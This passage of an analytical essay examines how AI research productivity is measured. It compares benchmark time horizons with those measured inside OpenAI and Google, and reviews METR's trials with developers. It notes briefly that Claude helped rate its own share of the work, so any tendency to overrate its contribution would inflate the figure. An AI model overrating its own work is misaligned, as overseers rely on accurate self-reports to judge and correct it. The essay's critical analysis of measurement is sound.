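Anthropic's definition can also make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude's share of a typical task rose from 45% to 55%, the task would switch from human-led to Claude-led. Claude also supplied some of the ratings, so any tendency to overrate its own contribution would raise the figure.

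### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle at work. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons at 80% success, then compares these with the length of task at which agents reach 80% success inside each company.

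When Naam compares matched models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures for the matched comparison, the matched benchmark horizons are between six and seven hours.

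Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to judge the result, while real work is messier. He also argues the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That seems hard to reconcile with a horizon of 12 minutes, but OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, and Naam's comparison requires success on 80% of tasks.

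OpenAI's two published time bands allow a rough check. If every task in a band takes the geometric mean of the band's limits, the bands represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the success rates gives these horizons:

| Internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only 30%. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, so the fitted curve became flatter and its 80% point moved little. The same data can therefore show rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

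The 80% figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because agents would reach 80% on tasks much shorter than those in either band. If the October success rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. If they were 44% and 37%, it would be less than four minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between about 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Data on shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate much more reliable.

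### What could explain a 33-fold gap

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some delegated tasks may be impossible.

Errors in converting from the ECI are unlikely to explain most of the matched gap. Epoch AI's rule equates five ECI points with one doubling of the time horizon. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points to explain all of it. That is nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

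The conversion is a bigger problem for the estimate of 26.7 hours. METR's November results put the best models' 50% horizon at about one working week. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the current 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours. That is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure, but much less than 133 times. METR's horizons are also uncertain. With the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered, a ratio of 33 could be anywhere from 14 to 76.

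If Anthropic's models are ahead, that would affect Naam's comparison with the best available models, since the internal data come from OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the result of the matched comparison, which uses the same models on both sides. Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work can't be converted into a time horizon.

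Impossible tasks could greatly lower the 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system the agent can't access, or give an instruction that makes no sense without a conversation from the day before. If a fifth of delegated tasks were like this, no agent could exceed 80% success, however short the tasks were. Removing those tasks from the fit for October would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. OpenAI's figures don't show how common such tasks are, and some of the failures reflect a real limitation, since a good human colleague would notice the problem and ask about it.

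Benchmark designers try to remove tasks like these, as OpenAI did when it screened SWE-bench. A time horizon measured on a benchmark is therefore closer to what an agent can do with complete instructions and the right access, while one measured inside a company also depends on how well staff prepare the work.

The gap may also exist because METR and OpenAI measure different people's time. METR's human times mostly come from skilled people who are new to the project, and in its small test such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to only about 22 to 79 minutes of that researcher's time. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is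 unclear how well that person knows the project.

Both of Naam's internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. If the same were true of work at OpenAI, making an agent slightly better could raise its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

The methods for judging success also differ. A benchmark applies the same grader to every attempt, while OpenAI's classifier must infer what a researcher wanted and whether the agent delivered it. If the classifier wrongly marked 10% of real successes as failures, an agent that always succeeded would score 90%, and the 80% horizon would look shorter than it is. If the classifier accepted plausible but faulty work, the horizon would look longer.

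The real gap is probably larger than it appears, because researchers are more likely to delegate a task if they think an agent can do it, and they may keep the hardest work for themselves. Agents would then have an even shorter horizon across all research work than across the tasks in OpenAI's data.

### METR's trials with developers

An agent can succeed at a task without saving anyone time, because people still have to write the instructions, wait and check the work. Companies often rely on staff to judge the overall benefit. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, and output is proportional to headcount, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

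*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a 12-fold gain from the company's internal models, a much higher figure than OpenAI's staff gave. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures don't establish that Anthropic's agents are seven times as useful as OpenAI's.

METR's early-2025 trial is a reason to be careful with both benchmark results and AI companies' reports about their own work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterward believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

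The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The mismatch between their impressions and their recorded times is more relevant to the company surveys, because it shows that even people who have just done the work can misjudge whether AI helped them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

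By then, the trial had a serious selection problem. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks on which AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only about 17%, and if they hold back all of them, it will measure none.

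METR also had trouble recording working time when developers ran several agents at once. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on another while waiting, and then return to check the result. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. It decided to redesign the experiment.

OpenAI's delegation data cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, which tends to make agents look better than they would across all work. Selection has the opposite effect in METR's trial, which lost many of the tasks that developers most wanted to do with AI.

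### Separating ability from measurement

The three companies' headline percentages differ largely because each company defines its measure differently. But the gap between 79% success on monitoring and 25% on serving code probably reflects a real difference in what agents can do, since OpenAI measured both at the same company in the same period. Some of the gap may come from differences in task length or in how easily the classifier could recognise success.

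There is also direct evidence that agents have poor research judgement, a weakness that better measurement wouldn't remove. OpenAI's interviewees criticised this judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, high-level planning still made up only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. Researchers may have chosen to keep that work for themselves, but METR's staff also found models' judgement lacking when they graded evaluations the models had designed.

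The 33-fold gap is harder to split among its causes. Measuring both sides by the time a researcher familiar with the work would take could remove most of the gap, and allowing for impossible tasks could remove some of the rest, but no one has measured either effect on OpenAI's tasks. The data do support Naam's warning that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean staff can leave an agent unsupervised on work that would take them several hours.

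OpenAI could save a random sample of delegated tasks, with the code as it was at the time, and give the same tasks to each new model. A higher success rate would then reflect better agents rather than a change in what researchers delegate. If the researchers also did some of those tasks themselves, OpenAI could measure the error in the time estimates. METR could ask the same researchers to estimate times for its benchmark tasks, which would make the two time horizons comparable.
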